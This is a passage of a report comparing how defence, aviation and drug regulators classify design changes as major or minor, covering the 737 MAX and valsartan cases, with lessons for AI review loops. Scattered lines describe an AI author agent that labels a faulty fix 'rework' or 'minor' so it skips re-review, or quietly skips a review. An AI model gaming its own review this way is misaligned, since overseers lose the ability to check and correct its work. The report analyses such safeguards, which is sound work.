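The list was much shorter for equipment that a company had developed with its own money. A change was Class I if it affected the form, fit, function or logistics support specified in the contract, or the contract's costs, guarantees or schedule. The parties could agree on stricter control.

Acquisition reforms that began in 1994 shifted "a major share" of the authority over changes to contractors, according to the Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), a handbook known as MIL-HDBK-61A. In most cases, the government would control only performance requirements and leave design details to the contractor. It would also check that the contractor's process was adequate rather than inspect the product. Under such a contract, a contractor could redesign the inside of a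 radar cabinet without sending the government a proposal, as long as the radar still met its requirements.

The reforms also left the department without a suitable standard. It replaced its 1992 standard with a commercial one, EIA-649, which set out principles rather than requirements, and programmes applied it inconsistently (Gurule and Christensen, 2015, *EIA-649-1 Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*). In 2011 a working group concluded that no existing standard met the department's needs. The Army issued a temporary standard in 2013, and EIA-649-1 followed in November 2014, after the drafting group worked through more than 3,750 comments. The group also updated DD Form 1692 and added detailed instructions.

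The current edition of that standard is *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020), from the engineering standards body SAE. It binds a contractor only if the buyer puts it in the contract. The buyer is expected to adapt it first, so two contractors can work under different rules for the same kind of change. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020) has replaced the 2001 handbook, but nobody can cite it as a requirement.

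### Requests for variance

An engineering change alters the baseline. To deliver something that departs from the baseline without changing it, a contractor submits a request for variance on DD Form 1694. For example, a machinist might drill the holes in 40 brackets a millimetre too far apart, and the contractor might think the brackets are still usable. The drawing stays as it is, and the next batch must match it.

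The Department of Defense's 1992 standard called these requests deviations if the contractor asked before making the item, and waivers if it asked during or after manufacture. Here too, the contractor proposed the grade, and disagreements went to the government. A departure that involved safety was critical. One that involved health, performance, durability, weight or a few similar matters was major, and anything else was minor, unless the design documents already graded the requirement.

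The grade determined who made the decision. Only a government contracting officer could approve a critical or major departure. The office that handled Class II changes could approve a minor deviation, and a minor waiver normally went to a local material review board, which decides what to do with defective items. The government aimed to answer within 30 days for the higher grades and 15 for minor ones. A contractor that graded a departure too low still needed a government decision, but got it sooner and from a less senior official. In a review loop that exempts minor revisions, a revision graded too low is not re-reviewed at all.

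The standard did not allow deviations or waivers for software code. A contractor that wanted to deliver code different from the approved listing had to propose an engineering change instead.

Today the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which runs most contract administration offices for the department, uses "variance" for both kinds of request. DCMA's *Discrepancy Processing* (2021) makes the need for government agreement depend on what the contractor intends to do with the defective item:

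- If the contractor wants to use the item as it is, or to repair it, the government must concur.
- If the contractor reworks the item until it matches the drawing, scraps it or returns it to its supplier, it needs no concurrence.

The likely reason is that no departure from the baseline reaches the government in the second group. But this is true only if the rework succeeded, which the contractor has to establish through its ordinary inspections. The agent in the payment example would have described its faulty fix as rework.

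DCMA also protects the checker's independence. Contractors have their own material review boards, and a DCMA specialist may attend the meetings. The specialist must wait until the contractor has made a formal decision and then decide alone whether to concur ("it is not a group decision", in the manual's words).

Under the 1992 standard, if a contractor needed the same departure from a requirement more than twice for the same item, the two sides had to discuss an engineering change, because either the requirement was too strict or the contractor hadn't fixed its process. DCMA's current policy discourages contractors from repeatedly offering defective material. Before the government accepts an item with a minor defect, DCMA officials must also consider whether it should ask for something in return, such as a lower price.

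### Weak points in the review

The government makes the final decision, but the class the contractor proposes affects how much the reviewer sees. Every proposal must include the first page of DD Form 1692. The other six pages, which describe the change and its effects more fully, are generally required only if the contractor calls the change major or if the first page can't describe it adequately. A contractor that wrongly calls a major change minor therefore also tends to send less of the information that would reveal the mistake.

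The 1992 rules had the same weakness. To get concurrence in a Class II change, the contractor had to identify the item, the larger assembly it belonged to, the contracts and the change document, then describe the change and give the reason for it. It did not have to explain why the change affected nothing on the list, so the government engineer had to work that out from a short description. The standard's outline of the contractor's process also put classification before evaluation, although an engineer can hardly know the effects of a change before evaluating it.

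DCMA's *Surveillance* (2025), the agency's current manual for engineers, requires them to review engineering change proposals and requests for variance unless the buying office has kept that work for itself. Engineers should review 100 percent of deliverables such as these, with a possible exception for sampling when they validate change proposals. The manual also recommends reviewing recurring deliverables less often where the risk allows, which is hard to reconcile with a 100 percent rule.

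When the buying office keeps the review, its staff still check the classification, at least in principle, but they may be further from the factory than the DCMA engineer. The engineer instead decides, based on risk, whether the contractor's whole process for handling changes needs an evaluation. That evaluation could reveal that a contractor habitually calls changes minor, even if nobody at DCMA reads the individual proposals.

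DCMA bases its risk ratings on two scores from 1 to 5, one for how likely the contractor is to break a requirement and one for how serious the result would be. The likelihood score depends mainly on the contractor's past performance, including its defect rates and the results of earlier surveillance. If there isn't enough information, the engineer sets both scores to 3, which counts as moderate risk, and reviews the rating after the first check. The manual recommends monthly or quarterly surveillance for high risks and allows yearly surveillance or none for low risks.

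There may also be too few engineers to do the work. A DCMA engineer who can't carry out all the required surveillance must record the missing hours as "unallocated". This leaves a record of what nobody checked, even though the work remains undone. An agent that quietly skips a review leaves no such record. Under the rewritten FAR, an agency that lacks the resources to administer a contract may decline a request to do so, but it must decline in writing.

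The head of a DCMA office can authorise "post review" for requests for variance, in which the government checks the contractor's decision afterwards. This saves time, but by then any mistake may already be in a finished product.

All these documents are rules and instructions, so they show what the government requires but give little evidence of how often a reviewer notices a wrong class. A government engineer who has many proposals to read and one page of information on each could easily agree with most of them out of habit.

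The government's check is weakest further down the supply chain. The prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government, is responsible for its subcontractors, and the contract administration office normally looks only at how well the prime contractor manages them. If the new pump maker later changes a seal inside its pump, its own engineers will probably be the first to decide whether to report the change. The radar contractor is supposed to check their decision, and the government may never hear of it.

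## Civil aviation: classification as a privilege that can be withdrawn

Civil aviation regulators let some companies decide the class of a change, whereas a defence contractor only proposes it. In Europe, an approved design company can classify a change to an airliner as minor and then approve it without asking the regulator. The regulator delegates this privilege to companies that have earned it, limits its use, and can withdraw it.

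The regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and the certified design becomes the baseline for later changes. The rules for those changes are in a regulation called Part 21, whose paragraphs have numbers such as 21.A.91.

### The test in 21.A.91

Under 21.A.91, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on the aircraft's mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational or environmental characteristics, or operational suitability data (which include pilot training requirements), or on anything else that affects its airworthiness. All other changes are major.

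Unlike the American defence list, this one is open-ended. An engineer can't finish it by ticking off named items, and "appreciable" needs judgement. EASA therefore gives seven conditions in its guidance, any of which makes a change major:

- The change requires an adjustment to the certification basis, the set of rules that the design had to meet.
- The company relies on a new interpretation of those rules.
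- The company wants to show compliance by a method that EASA has not accepted for this kind of change.
- The change needs a considerable amount of new evidence, or a considerable reassessment of the old evidence.
- It alters the aircraft's airworthiness or operating limitations.
- An airworthiness directive makes it mandatory.
- It introduces or affects a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

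The first four conditions concern the rules and the evidence more than the aircraft. They help when an effect is hard to predict. An engineer may not know whether a new coating will let a bracket corrode sooner, but does know whether EASA has accepted the proposed corrosion test before. In the payment example, nobody could have shown that the fix worked without writing a new kind of test, so a similar condition would have made that revision major.

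An airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, is the closest match in aviation to a reviewer's required revision. A change that carries out such an order is major by default, but EASA and the company can agree to treat a simple change as minor because EASA is already involved. More generally, a company that finds its change major under the conditions can't reclassify the change itself, but it can ask for a lower class, and EASA can then take responsibility for the reclassification.

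EASA specifically lists some document changes as minor, such as spelling corrections and translations of an approved flight manual. The master minimum equipment list sets out what may be broken when an aircraft takes off, and a change to it is minor if it requires more working units of an item or a faster repair. Changes that relax the list are not automatically minor.

### How the test applies to software

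Aviation engineers also grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. "Major" is the higher class for a change, but only the second-lowest grade for a failure. The grade of a failure helps determine the class of a change. If a system's failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, a change to that system should be classified as major. If the failure would only be "major", the change is major when it needs a new method of showing compliance, affects what pilots see or operate, or introduces a new type of function. A company that underestimates the severity of a failure can therefore also classify the change too low.

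Certified software has levels, with level A for the most critical. Where a failure would be at least "major", EASA's examples make a software change major in these cases:

- It alters the executable code of level A or B software, unless it only varies a parameter within a range that earlier certification work already verified.
- It moves software up to, or down from, level A, B or C.
- It deeply changes level C code, for example when engineers rework the software for a new processor.

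The size of the edit matters only for level C. Altering one line of level A code makes a change major. A new parameter value can be minor if earlier tests covered the whole range. A payment team could apply the same exemption to a cut in retries from three to two, provided its tests had covered both values.

A parameter change can still be major despite the exemption. EASA's flight examples classify an adjustment to a gain, a parameter that sets how strongly a control system responds, as major if it worsens the aircraft's handling. The guidance warns engineers to consider such interactions between disciplines. Under its information security examples, opening a network port on a certified system can be major if it creates a new path for an attack.

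### Who may classify

Under 21.A.95, either EASA or an approved design organisation classifies and approves a minor change. The organisation's authority comes from 21.A.263(c), which treats classifying changes and approving minor ones as separate privileges. EASA requires an organisation to hold both privileges for the technical area concerned before it can handle minor changes alone.

To get the classification privilege, a company writes a procedure for EASA to assess. EASA expects it to cover roughly these steps:

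1. Engineers identify every part, system, manual and limitation that the change affects, along with any airworthiness directives that apply to them.
2. They identify the certification rules for those items and record why their information is adequate.
3. They analyse the effects of the change against those rules and choose a class.
4. If they are in doubt, they contact EASA.
5. They record the decision, with reasons unless the case is straightforward, where EASA can easily find it for a sample check.
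6. An authorised signatory accepts the class. The procedure says who may sign for which products.

In civil aviation, changes are classified after the analysis, unlike in the old American defence standard. In a full design organisation, the signatory also belongs to the airworthiness function, which deals with EASA and checks compliance documents. This makes the signatory somewhat independent of the design team, although they have the same employer.

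A minor aircraft change must still meet the certification rules. If showing this takes additional work, someone who did not create the compliance data must verify them. The verifier may work alongside the people who created the data, so the independence is limited. If the company decides that no further demonstration is necessary, an authorised engineer approves the change without this verification. A wrong judgement at that point is the most likely to go unnoticed.

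EASA partly makes up for this by asking a company that approves a change itself to describe it in as much detail as if EASA were approving it, so that auditors can assess the change later.

### Keeping and losing the privilege

EASA audits a company before approving it. The approval has no expiry date but depends on continued compliance. Under EASA's *21.B.430 Initial certification procedure* and the paragraphs that follow it, the regulator plans its oversight in cycles of up to 24 months. Each cycle should include at least one on-site audit. Inspectors also examine samples of the company's work and can arrive unannounced. A company with a good record can get a cycle of 36 months, or 48 if it also reports continuously on its own safety performance and compliance.

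Auditors issue a level 1 finding when they find a breach that could lead to an unsafe condition. The company then has at most 21 working days to correct it. If it doesn't, the regulator must prohibit or limit the activities involved and can suspend or revoke the approval, in whole or in part. Other breaches are level 2. The company initially has up to three months to correct these, and they become level 1 if it doesn't correct them in time. Fraudulent use of the approval is always level 1.

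A company can also earn the right to approve certain major changes. The changes must closely resemble ones that EASA has already approved for the same company, and EASA must have rated the company's recent performance as at least "medium". Even then, the company can't use this privilege for a change that an airworthiness directive requires, or for one modelled on a change that later proved not to comply. It also regularly sends EASA a list of the changes it has approved.

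Some smaller applicants have no design organisation approval. Under EASA's *AMC/GM to Part 21* (2019), they too write a classification procedure and name people who can sign classifications, but the signed classifications are only proposals, and EASA must approve each one. Government concurrence in defence works similarly. EASA describes the arrangement as a possible starting phase towards full approval, so a company can build a record of checked classifications before it makes any alone.

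### The American rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses nearly the same test. Under 14 CFR 21.93, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or other characteristics affecting airworthiness, and all other changes are major (*Changes to Type Certificates*, eCFR, the government's online text, August 2026).

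For a major change, 21.97 requires the applicant to give the FAA supporting data, show that the change complies and certify in a statement that it does. For a minor change, 21.95 allows approval "under a method acceptable to the FAA" before the applicant submits any data.

The regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to classify a change. MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement parts, made this objection in *New proposed standards for distinguishing major minor changes in type design* (2009), when the FAA proposed guidance that assumed such a duty. The FAA has kept its view, and its later policy statement, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, requires a certificate holder to classify any change it proposes to its own design.

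Two other American rules limit how much depends on the word "minor". A voluntary change that may make an aircraft noisier is generally an "acoustical change" as well as a major or minor one, so a company can't hide an increase in noise by classifying the change as minor. Under 21.101, the FAA itself decides whether a change is "significant", which affects whether the company must meet newer safety rules. The FAA considers the change together with all relevant earlier ones, which makes it harder to split a large redesign into changes that look harmless on their own.

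When a company wants a change approved in a second country, EASA expects the company to classify the change under its home country's rules. The home authority is responsible for the classification, and the foreign authority must accept it.

### FAA work done by company staff

The FAA also delegates much of its checking. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes how Congress encouraged the FAA to pass certification work to manufacturers' employees and consultants. A large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which some of its employees, called unit members, decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The manufacturer still pays them.

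The obvious danger is pressure from the employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by House Transportation Committee investigators, 39% of responding unit members reported potential undue pressure. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, also found signs of undue pressure.

US law now prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with unit members' FAA work. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*, each violation carries a fine, and unit members must report interference quickly. The law's definition of interference, reprinted in FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, covers harassment and threats, as well as other duties that conflict with the FAA work. An author agent that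 classifies its own revision always has such a conflict.

Unit members can also bypass their managers and talk to FAA staff directly. Under another section of the law, reprinted by CustomsMobile, neither the company nor the FAA may stop them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a well-documented test of delegation. Boeing developed it as a change to the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from one sensor activated a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

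MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. Boeing originally wanted it for steep turns at high speed, where the MAX's new engines made the nose tend to rise. According to the House committee's final report of September 2020, the first version acted only if both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to improve handling at low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer needed a high g-force, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set it off.

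Boeing graded an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, below hazardous and catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that this grade assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter the stabiliser's movement. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not reproduce a faulty sensor and the several alarms it would cause. The House investigators found that in one 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance let designers assume a response within about four seconds.

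The FAA knew less than Boeing about how MCAS had grown. According to the House report, Boeing staff noted in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority agreed. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 expansion of MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

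Those officials graded the difference in training between the MAX and the older 737 on a scale from A to E. They chose level B, training that pilots could complete on a computer rather than in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. The group believed that MCAS operated only in high-speed turns, and its final report didn't mention the function. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

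Only some of these decisions classified a change:

| Decision | Who made it | Was it a classification of a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the MAX as an amendment to the 737's certificate | The FAA, on Boeing's application | Yes. The MAX as a whole went through the process for major changes |
| Describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim | Boeing, with a unit member's agreement | No, but "new function" is the kind of fact on which a class can depend |
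| Grade an unintended activation as "major" | Boeing | No. This was the severity of a failure |
| Expand MCAS without sending the FAA documents that detailed it | Boeing | Not under 21.93, because the FAA had not yet approved the MAX design. In effect, Boeing treated the revision as needing no new FAA assessment |
| Set training at level B | The FAA | Not of the design. Under EASA's guidance, though, level B or below makes the related change to pilot training data minor, and level C or above makes it major |

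Boeing therefore did not get MCAS approved by classifying a major change as minor under 21.93, and the case provides little evidence about how well companies use that privilege. The 2016 expansion is the closest match for an agent that exempts its own revision from review. Boeing made MCAS more powerful while the design was still under review, and the reviewers who most needed to know did not look at it again.

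The FAA set the training grade itself but got it wrong because it relied on Boeing for the facts. A separate classifier in a review loop could fail the same way if it read only the author agent's summary of a revision.

### The 2020 law and delegation in 2026

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Another law, enacted 24 days before the first crash, had required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved procedures manual, with exceptions. The 2020 law removed that requirement, according to the amendment notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reported that it also gave the FAA direct approval of unit members and required the agency to appoint safety advisors to work with them.

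The law also requires airliner manufacturers to disclose "safety critical information" to the FAA. This includes the workings and possible failures of any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any later design change that would "materially alter" what they have submitted. This duty applies however the change is classified, and it closely fits the 2016 expansion.

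In November 2023, the FAA applied the same idea to classification. Under its policy statement, a change that would materially alter safety critical information isn't minor, so a certificate holder can't approve it as one. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, linked the policy to MCAS, although the MAX had already gone through the process for major changes. The policy would matter more for a similar change to an aircraft already in service. Someone at the company must still judge what "materially" means, and the policy statement alone has no legal force. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed a binding rule on disclosure.

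The basic American test was still in force in August 2026. Section 21.93 defined a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect", and section 21.95 allowed such a change to be approved before the FAA had seen any data.

The FAA also still delegates work to Boeing, though it withdrew some of that authority and later restored part of it. After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing's staff from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them is separate from classifying changes. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

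## Pharmaceuticals: published lists, default classes and regulators who can overrule

Medicines regulators leave less of the decision to the company than EASA does. Their general tests resemble aviation's "no appreciable effect", but they also publish lists that assign particular kinds of change to a class. A company still classifies its own change first, because it must choose which kind of notice to send. For some classes, the regulator then has a fixed number of days to overrule the company's classification.

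Changes to a medicine are judged against the file that the regulator approved before it went on sale. In the United States this file is the new drug application (NDA), which covers the drug's contents and how the company makes and tests it. The European Union's equivalent is the marketing authorisation. Any departure from the file involves two decisions. A quality unit inside the company decides whether the change may go ahead. The change is also assigned a class, which determines what the company must show the regulator and whether it must do so before or after patients receive the product.

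### A second approval inside the company

US rules require every manufacturer of finished drugs to have a quality control unit. Section 211.22, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, gives this unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

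Section 211.100 applies the same principle to changes in written production procedures. The departments concerned draft, review and approve a change, and the quality control unit must then review and approve it too (Code of Federal Regulations, *Written procedures; deviations*, 2019). Section 211.192 also requires the unit to review production records (eCFR, *Production record review*), so it can catch an unapproved change later, but only if the records are true.

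The European rules on good manufacturing practice are more explicit about independence. They require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, and a "qualified person" to certify each batch before the company sells it. For active ingredients, the substances that give a medicine its effect, Europe and the United States both use an international guide, ICH Q7, which requires a quality unit independent of production.

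The quality unit's staff work for the company, so its independence is limited. But the unit must approve a change to a production procedure whatever the regulator's class for it, so calling the change minor only affects when the regulator sees it. In the payment example, the label "minor" removed the last check in the agent's review loop.

### Four ways to tell the FDA

The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sorts changes to an approved drug application by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as far as these matter for safety or effectiveness. The rule is section 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, in the eCFR. A "supplement" is an addition to the approved application.

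| Class | Potential for harm | What the company sends | When it may distribute the changed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | A supplement | After the FDA approves it |
| Notice 30 days before distribution | Moderate | A supplement | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA objects |
| Immediate notice | Moderate, in categories the FDA has designated | A supplement | As soon as the FDA receives it |
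| Annual report | Minimal | An entry in the next annual report | At once |

Gonzalez Berrios (2025), in slides for a conference on generic drugs, summarises the same scheme as high, moderate and low risk.

"Substantial", "moderate" and "minimal" would be hard to apply on their own, so the regulation gives examples of each. A change to the formulation generally needs prior approval, and so does one that may affect sterility. Replacing a machine with another of the same design and operating principles normally goes in the annual report, as does an editorial correction to a label. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA*, a guidance document from 2004, sorts further kinds of change under the same headings. (An ANDA is the application for a generic drug.)

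Some of the examples depend on whether a change adds a safeguard or removes one, because removing one is riskier. A company that adds a test to give more assurance of quality can use immediate notice. If it deletes a test to comply with an official compendium, a published book of drug standards, it must wait 30 days. Other changes to the approved specifications generally need prior approval. Similarly, a company can strengthen a warning on a label at once but usually needs approval for other changes to the text.

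The examples are not exhaustive, and section 314.70 has no default class for a change that matches none of them, so the company itself must judge the potential for harm. It must also assess the effects of every manufacturing change before it distributes the product.

### Thirty days to object

In a 30-day notice, the company proposes both the change and its class. If the FDA replies within 30 days that the change needs prior approval, the company must not distribute the changed drug until it has that approval. The FDA only has to conclude that the change belongs in the higher class, not show that it is harmful. The FDA can also stop distribution because information is missing, and the company must then wait until it has supplied that information.

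A drug company that uses the 30-day notice must supply the same information as for prior approval, including a detailed description of the change, the methods and studies it used to assess the effects, and the resulting data. A defence contractor, by contrast, can often send less information about a minor change. A drug company that chooses the lower class therefore waits less, but the regulator still receives any evidence that the class is wrong.

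If the FDA does not reply, the company may start distribution on the thirtieth day. The FDA's silence isn't concurrence, because nobody at the agency has recorded agreement and the supplement is still awaiting a decision. If the FDA later rejects the supplement, it can order the company to stop distributing the changed drug, but patients may already have taken it. A review loop with a similar time limit would also need a way to undo a merge, though undoing the merge wouldn't necessarily undo harm such as charging a customer's card twice.

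Section 314.70 sets no waiting period for changes reported in the annual report. The company must state that it has assessed the effects of each change, describe the change fully, give its date and include the data from any tests. The FDA can use this information to check the classification only after the company has made the change.

A company can also lose access to the lower classes. If significant questions about the integrity of the data behind an NDA have led the FDA to assess the application's validity, the regulation requires prior approval for changes to that drug. The details of each change then matter less, because the FDA no longer trusts the evidence that would support a lower class.

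### Types IA, IB and II in Europe

European law calls a change to a marketing authorisation a variation. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1234/2008* (2008), in its amended form, defines three main types by their effect on a medicine's quality, safety or efficacy:

- A Type IA variation has minimal impact or none. The company makes the change first and notifies the authority within 12 months, or immediately for certain listed changes. The authority reviews the notification within 30 days, and the company must stop using any change it rejects.
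- A Type II variation may have a significant impact. The company needs approval first, and the authority normally has 60 days for its assessment, with pauses while it waits for more information.
- A Type IB variation is neither of these. The company notifies the authority beforehand and waits 30 days from the start of the procedure. If it hears nothing in that time, the law treats the change as accepted.

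*New variations guidelines to streamline lifecycle management of medicines*, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), gives a company's change of address as an example of Type IA, an agreed safety update as Type IB and a new use for the medicine as Type II. A fourth category, the extension, covers a short list of larger changes that authorities evaluate as they would a new medicine. EMA handles medicines authorised for the whole EU, and national authorities handle the rest.

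Companies rarely have to start from these broad definitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025), which have applied since 15 January 2026, list individual changes and their types in an annex. For a Type IA change, the annex also gives conditions, and the company must confirm that the change meets all of them. A change that fails any condition goes up a class. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The Guidelines on the revised Variations Framework are applicable* (2026), the new guidelines moved several kinds of change into lower classes but attached stricter conditions and often required more documents.

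This makes a wrong classification easier to identify, as with the named items on the American defence list, because someone else can check the company's confirmation against the record, condition by condition.

The authority handles a group of variations according to the highest type in it, so a company can't get a serious change into a lower class by grouping it with minor ones.

Companies also could not choose whichever set of rules suited them during the 2026 transition. Under the *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework* from HMA, the network of national medicines authorities, the applicable guidelines depended on the submission date for Types IB and II, and on the date the company made the change for Type IA. Authorities would not validate an application that used one of the new categories early.

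### When a change is not on the list

No annex can list every variation, so a variation is Type IB by default if the regulation, the guidelines and any published rulings don't classify it. The company therefore can't make an unlisted change first and report it up to a year later, however harmless it considers the change, but the change doesn't automatically need a full assessment either.

Type IB, the middle class, works as a default because the authority checks the classification first. It has seven days to check whether the change can be Type IB and whether the notification is valid. If the change is unlisted and the authority thinks it may have a significant impact, the 30-day period for Type IB doesn't start, and the company has to amend its application to meet the requirements for Type II.

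A default of "minor" would be much less safe in a loop where nobody made that first check. The choice of a default for agents therefore depends on whether somebody has the power and the time to move a revision from the middle class to a higher one.

A company can also request Type II itself. The European Commission now requires a detailed justification whether the company submits an unlisted change as Type IB or requests Type II. The requirement for Type II is probably meant to discourage companies from requesting a full assessment whenever they are unsure, since full assessments take up the authority's time. The justification also gives the official doing the seven-day check an argument to test. The old American defence standard did not require a justification for a minor change.

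A company that wants to know the class before it files can request a recommendation under Article 5 of the regulation from EMA or the relevant national authority, depending on how the medicine was authorised. The company should get an answer within 60 days. A straightforward Type IB notification takes about 37 days, so a company in a hurry may prefer to file and see whether the authority objects. A recommendation is more useful when the company has not yet decided which studies to run, since the class affects how much evidence it will need.

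EMA and the national authorities publish these recommendations without the confidential details. When a recommendation creates a new classification, the Commission adds it to the guidelines. One company's question can therefore become a rule for every company, so the next one doesn't have to make the same judgement with its own product at stake. National authorities can also request recommendations, so the list also grows when a regulator is unsure.

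The regulation makes an exception for emergencies. If new information shows a risk to public health, a company can propose temporary "urgent safety restrictions" on how doctors or patients use a medicine, and it must notify the authorities immediately. If they raise no objection within 24 hours, the restrictions count as accepted, and the company must apply for the corresponding variation within 15 days. The first decision is faster, but a formal review still follows, much as it did under the old defence rule for parts that didn't fit together.

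### Agreeing the class before the change exists

A company usually classifies a change when it already wants to make it. By then it may have bought the equipment or promised a delivery, and a higher class means delay. US and European regulators let companies settle part of the classification earlier.

Under section 314.70(e), a company can submit a protocol for a specified type of manufacturing change. The protocol describes the tests and studies, and the results that would show no harm to the drug. The FDA must approve the protocol before the company distributes any drug made with the change. An approved protocol may justify a lower reporting class for that type of change. Later changes to the protocol also need approval, so the company can't loosen the criteria after a bad result without the FDA's approval.

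Suppose a company expects to replace its drying ovens in a few years. It might agree with the FDA in advance to make three batches in the new ovens and test each for moisture, strength and impurities against fixed limits. When the ovens arrive, the main question is whether the batches pass, which leaves much less room for argument than whether the change has "minimal potential to have an adverse effect". A reviewer could likewise specify in the original finding which tests an author agent's fix must pass to skip re-review.

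The European version is the post-approval change management protocol. It is one of several tools under Article 6a of the regulation, which also allows companies to rely on ranges of process settings agreed with the authority.

ICH Q12, a guideline adopted in 2019, applies this approach to the whole approved file. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies develop common technical guidelines. Q12 defines "established conditions" as the parts of the file that are necessary to assure the product's quality and that a company can't change without involving the regulator. The company proposes which details are established conditions and a reporting class for changes to each, and the regulator decides whether to approve the proposal. For example, the temperature of a critical reaction might be an established condition, while the make of the stirring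 motor might not, in which case the company could change the motor under its own quality system.

This addresses an old vagueness in American law. Section 314.70 tells companies to notify the FDA about changes to "each condition established in an approved NDA", but an NDA can run to many thousands of pages, and the regulation doesn't specify which details are conditions. Without an agreed list, a company can avoid reporting a change by deciding that the detail was never a condition. Q12 also describes a product lifecycle management document, in which the company records the established conditions and their classes. EMA now lists that document among the tools for companies in Europe, and Simmons & Simmons describe the new European guidelines as building on Q12.

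Advance agreement weakens the incentive to downgrade but does not remove it. A company still benefits from a generous protocol, although it has to defend the protocol to a regulator before it knows what the tests will show. Somebody must later decide whether the protocol covers a particular change, and the protocol can only include tests for problems that somebody has thought of.

### One solvent under both systems

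A hypothetical company sells a blood pressure tablet in the United States and Europe. Its chemists want to increase the yield by using a different solvent in one step of making the active ingredient, which would change one word in the written instructions.

The company first assesses the new solvent's possible effects, such as reactions with the other ingredients or new impurities. Production drafts the revised procedure, and the quality unit approves or rejects it. If the unit rejects it, the company doesn't need to tell a regulator.

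If the unit approves, the company has to classify the change for each market. In the United States, prior approval covers changes in making an active ingredient that "may affect the impurity profile", meaning the kinds and amounts of unwanted substances in it. A new solvent plausibly could, so the company should file for prior approval even if it doesn't believe the impurities would be dangerous, unless a specific FDA rule or guidance document allows a lighter route. Because the requirement covers changes that "may" affect the profile, tests that find no new impurity don't prove that the change falls outside it.

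In Europe, the company looks for the change in the annex to the guidelines and checks any conditions. If the solvent may have a significant impact on the medicine's quality or safety, the change is Type II. Applying the general European definition therefore means judging significance, which the American entry on impurities doesn't require. If the annex doesn't settle the class, the company can ask for a recommendation, file as Type IB with a justification, or request Type II.

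If the change belongs in the highest class in both places but the company, keen to start, chooses a lower one, the regulator's first chance to notice depends on how far the company has downgraded it.

| The company treats the change as | First opportunity for the regulator to correct the class | Could patients already have the new tablets? |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day notice (US) | During the 30 days before distribution | No, if the FDA objects in time |
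| Annual report (US) | When the FDA reads the next annual report | Yes |
| Type IB (EU) | The seven-day check | No |
| Type IA (EU) | After notification, up to 12 months after the change | Yes |
| Not reportable | None, unless something else reveals the change | Yes |

The further a company places a change below its correct class, the later the regulator checks it. This is unavoidable if the lowest class is to save any time, but it makes the regulator's authority to overrule a company weakest where the company has made the worst mistake. Published conditions partly compensate, because a Type IA notification that falsely confirms they are met is easy to reject once somebody reads it.

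### The valsartan impurity

A real solvent change had much worse consequences. Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer, made valsartan, an active ingredient in blood pressure medicines, for other companies. According to FDA's *Warning Letter Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), the company approved a new process with a different solvent in November 2011 because it wanted to improve the process, increase the yield and reduce costs.

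The company did not adequately consider whether the solvent could break down and form harmful impurities. It also failed to consider whether it needed new test methods to detect unexpected impurities. In its own investigation, the company later found that the solvent was one of three factors that together produced NDMA, a probable human carcinogen.

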